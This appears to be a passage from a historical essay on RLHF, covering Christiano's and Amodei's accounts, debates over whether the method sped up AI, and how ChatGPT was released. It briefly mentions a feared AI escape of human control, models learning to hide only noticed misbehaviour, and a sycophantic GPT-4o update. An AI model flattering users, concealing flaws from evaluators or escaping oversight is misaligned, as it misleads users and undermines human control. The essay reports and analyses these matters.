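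Christiano adds some history that the papers leave out. In 2017 he considered using only simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. That summer he and Alec Radford tried the method on an older kind of language model, but the results did not look good enough to continue. He had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and says his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. That estimate is roughly right, since he had allowed about a year from the first paper in June 2017 and the work took 27 months.

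If he remembers the prototype correctly, he was thinking about language while the published examples were still robots and video games. Nobody published the prototype, so his recollection is the only evidence outsiders have of it.

### How much human feedback sped up products

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He writes that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered to them. In a footnote added much later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

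In 2020 Christiano had told job applicants that GPT-3's misalignment "matters to OpenAI's bottom line". The two statements are compatible, because imitation also reduces misalignment, and the first InstructGPT model on the API used only imitation. But after stressing the commercial value to job applicants, he played it down when answering critics.

OpenAI's results fit poorly with "nearly as well". On the Bradley-Terry scale, labelers' choices imply that imitation alone accounts for a little over 40% of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3. But these choices measure how often people prefer an answer, not how much more they would pay for it, so Christiano could still be right about revenue.

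Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He remembered Christiano thinking a large effect unlikely, because otherwise more companies would already have been working on RLHF, but said he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF and that his team did so before it was a big deal commercially, which doesn't settle how big a deal he had expected it to become.

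Christiano thought other causes mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users, made it easy to access, and released it when few people had noticed how much language models had improved. He believed that training it to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He was right that RLHF was not the only difference, since ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5, a newer model than GPT-3. His claim about imitation is harder to check.

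Habryka later cited Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF, because it behaved much worse than ChatGPT. But he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter blamed poor training, pointing out that Bing Chat repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

The two men came closer to agreeing on the numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including what large technology companies spend internally, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen.

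The objection Christiano found most compelling was that researchers could have waited, because most follow-up work on RLHF went badly with GPT-3 and started working only with later models. He admitted that he had expected interesting results from debate and similar methods with Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He thought the best case against his group was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. These admissions are more credible than his estimate of a few days because they count against him.

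Another objection is that RLHF hides problems, since a model learns to avoid only the bad behavior that people notice. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 was a failure of this kind.

### Whether alignment work is dual-use

In late 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano whether alignment methods can also be used for bad ends (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). Christiano by then headed the Alignment Research Center and was a member of the trust that will choose most of Anthropic's board. He agreed that the methods are "super universally applicable". He said that getting a system to do what its owner wants is part of what makes AI usable, for an authoritarian government as much as for anyone else.

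He granted that less alignment work would give society a wider margin of safety against malicious uses of AI. But he said this was one of the ways of getting that margin that sacrificed the most, and he would rather hold back computing power or the most capable models. He still thought that alignment work reduced the risk of an AI takeover by enough to justify the faster progress. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT was harmful on balance, but less harmful than faster AI progress in general, because governments had started to prepare sooner.

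This is consistent with his 80,000 Hours interview. If people also prefer the safer system, AI becomes more attractive to use, so his plan depended on the effect his critics object to. The warnings in the 2020 impact statement he co-wrote do not include speeding up the whole field.

Patel credits Christiano with inventing RLHF. Christiano said that the idea was simple, that someone would have done it eventually, and that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". His modesty is consistent with the 2017 paper, which makes no claim to the basic idea, but it also works in his favor, because a person who sped up something inevitable carries less of the blame for it.

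### Amodei on scaling and human feedback

In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published in late 2024, Amodei says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". He explains that earlier language models were not smart enough for it. By his account, OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly to give its safety researchers models smart enough to train on human judgments.

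Amodei said similar things before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences. OpenAI's post on the GPT-2 experiments gives nearly the same aim. In Amodei's 2019 remark, the conversation is a way to learn what people value, and he mentions no customers. In March 2022, in remarks Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, he described his group's bet at OpenAI as "basically scaling plus safety".

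"The whole reason" is still too strong. In the same conversation, another co-founder says instead that the safety team worked on scaling because good forecasts of AI progress would make others take the team seriously. Amodei himself told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed both that more computing power would keep improving the models and that they needed something besides scale. He also said, at a Council on Foreign Relations event, that OpenAI's leaders generally accepted the case for scaling. According to Hao, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, backed GPT-3 to test his ideas about scale, and Greg Brockman backed it to raise the company's profile.

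Human feedback was probably a real reason for building larger models, though one of several, and it explains more about GPT-2 than about GPT-3. Amodei now runs a company that sells large models, so he has an interest in describing their growth as safety work.

### The safety team and the API decision

Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, draws on interviews with people who were there. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the safety team thought the API especially dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code. They feared that such a program might rewrite its own code and escape human control. OpenAI launched the API anyway and largely overruled the team's later requests for tighter controls, and Amodei left to found Anthropic.

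This objection does not appear in the public documents of 2020. In his hiring notice, Christiano treated the API as a place to try out alignment methods, so people working on safety did not all view the API the same way. The study guide is also weak evidence of the dispute. It condenses a book that relies partly on memories, and Amodei's departure gave both sides a reason to remember the quarrel in their own favor. The team reportedly feared losing control of the model. The guide mentions no concern about flattery or about users growing dependent.

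Hao also describes demand for something like an assistant before the API existed. In early 2019 Microsoft was considering an investment in OpenAI, and Bill Gates was the one holdout. He wanted a research assistant, a model that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them. OpenAI's researchers trained a larger version of GPT-2, partly on tasks closer to what Gates had in mind, and showed it to him that April. Five months later, Ziegler and colleagues published their GPT-2 experiments, which did not include answering questions. So some people at OpenAI were thinking about a research assistant by 2019, though they were doing so to win over an investor.

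According to SuperSummary, OpenAI's leaders in 2021 saw the API's success as a reason to commercialize larger models. Their plans included using RLHF and building an agent that could do tasks such as sending an email. DeepMind's 2018 agenda had used email only as a research example.

### What ChatGPT's makers thought they were releasing

Will Douglas Heaven interviewed Schulman, Leike, Fedus and Agarwal three months after ChatGPT's release for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). Agarwal said OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a "research preview", a more polished version of two-year-old technology that would also collect feedback from the public. Fedus said the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

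Some outside evidence supports these modest expectations. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to a journalist the day before the launch and presented it as an incremental update to InstructGPT, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), which Mesazona (2023) reposted. But "research preview" was also a label that managers had chosen. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which excerpts an article from November 2025, reports that OpenAI told staff not to call the release a product launch, while Sam Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market. This suggests that Altman expected some market for ChatGPT, even if he didn't know its size.

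The four gave similar explanations of what was new. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ much from earlier models on standard benchmarks, but was easier to use and better at inferring intent. Users could also get what they wanted "by going back and forth", he said. Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had helped a lot. Leike said that labelers had also judged qualities specific to an assistant, such as whether it asked a question when a request was unclear. This was the kind of dialogue training on feedback that Ziegler and colleagues had argued for in 2019.

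Agarwal said the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same unwanted outputs. Schulman worried most about invented facts, and limited tests suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more accurate than earlier models. The team was comparing models, whereas OpenAI's 2020 review of customers' applications had also considered how people would use a model. In that respect, ChatGPT was very different from an API for developers.

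Agarwal also said that the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences. This sounds less automatic in Leike's description in the same interview, which lists refusing certain tasks among the things an assistant should do. Leike gives a better example of an unplanned effect, which is that the model began answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI" because labelers ranked such answers highly, though nobody had told it to. Agarwal explained that the labelers had begun to reward what they considered good practice. In 2019 labelers had likewise added a preference of their own, for copied sentences.

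Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would care about ChatGPT's politics, and Leike said it was very hard to foresee the real safety problems before a release. The interview took place two years before the GPT-4o update, and none of the four people interviewed mentioned flattery or dependence.

### Three kinds of surprise

By late 2022 nobody at OpenAI was surprised that training on human feedback worked. Christiano calls the first project, the 2017 work on robots and games, "surprisingly successful", but he had been too optimistic about language. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built a model at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. They would have needed to know which methods and data would work, which researchers were still trying to find out at the time.

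The appeal of chat was less certain. In a Verge article reposted by Techyes (2024), members of the team recall that people saw chatbots as a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedents. The team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping the focus broad. Some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Fedus told Heaven that the odds were against any general-purpose chatbot, but a private beta had made the team confident that people might enjoy this one.

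OpenAI seems to have come to chat through its work on instruction following. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of Schulman's interview with Patel (2024), says that OpenAI first trained models to follow instructions so that users could ask directly for what they wanted. Google's chatbots of the same period took on personas and were mainly for fun. OpenAI knew that some people liked to talk to its models, because the API's early customers had included a companion chatbot and a text game. It had much less evidence that they would use the same chat window for help with essays and recipes.

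The size of the audience surprised everyone who has spoken about it. Schulman told Heaven that he expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not mainstream popularity, and Leike said of its spread, "we don't understand. We don't know." These statements are convenient for a company that critics accuse of releasing a product too early, but other evidence supports them. Willison (2023) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, a tenth of the number who came within five days. Khaleej Times reports that ChatGPT also had frequent outages in its first months because it ran out of processing power. If OpenAI had expected tens of millions of users, it would probably have secured more computing power before the launch.
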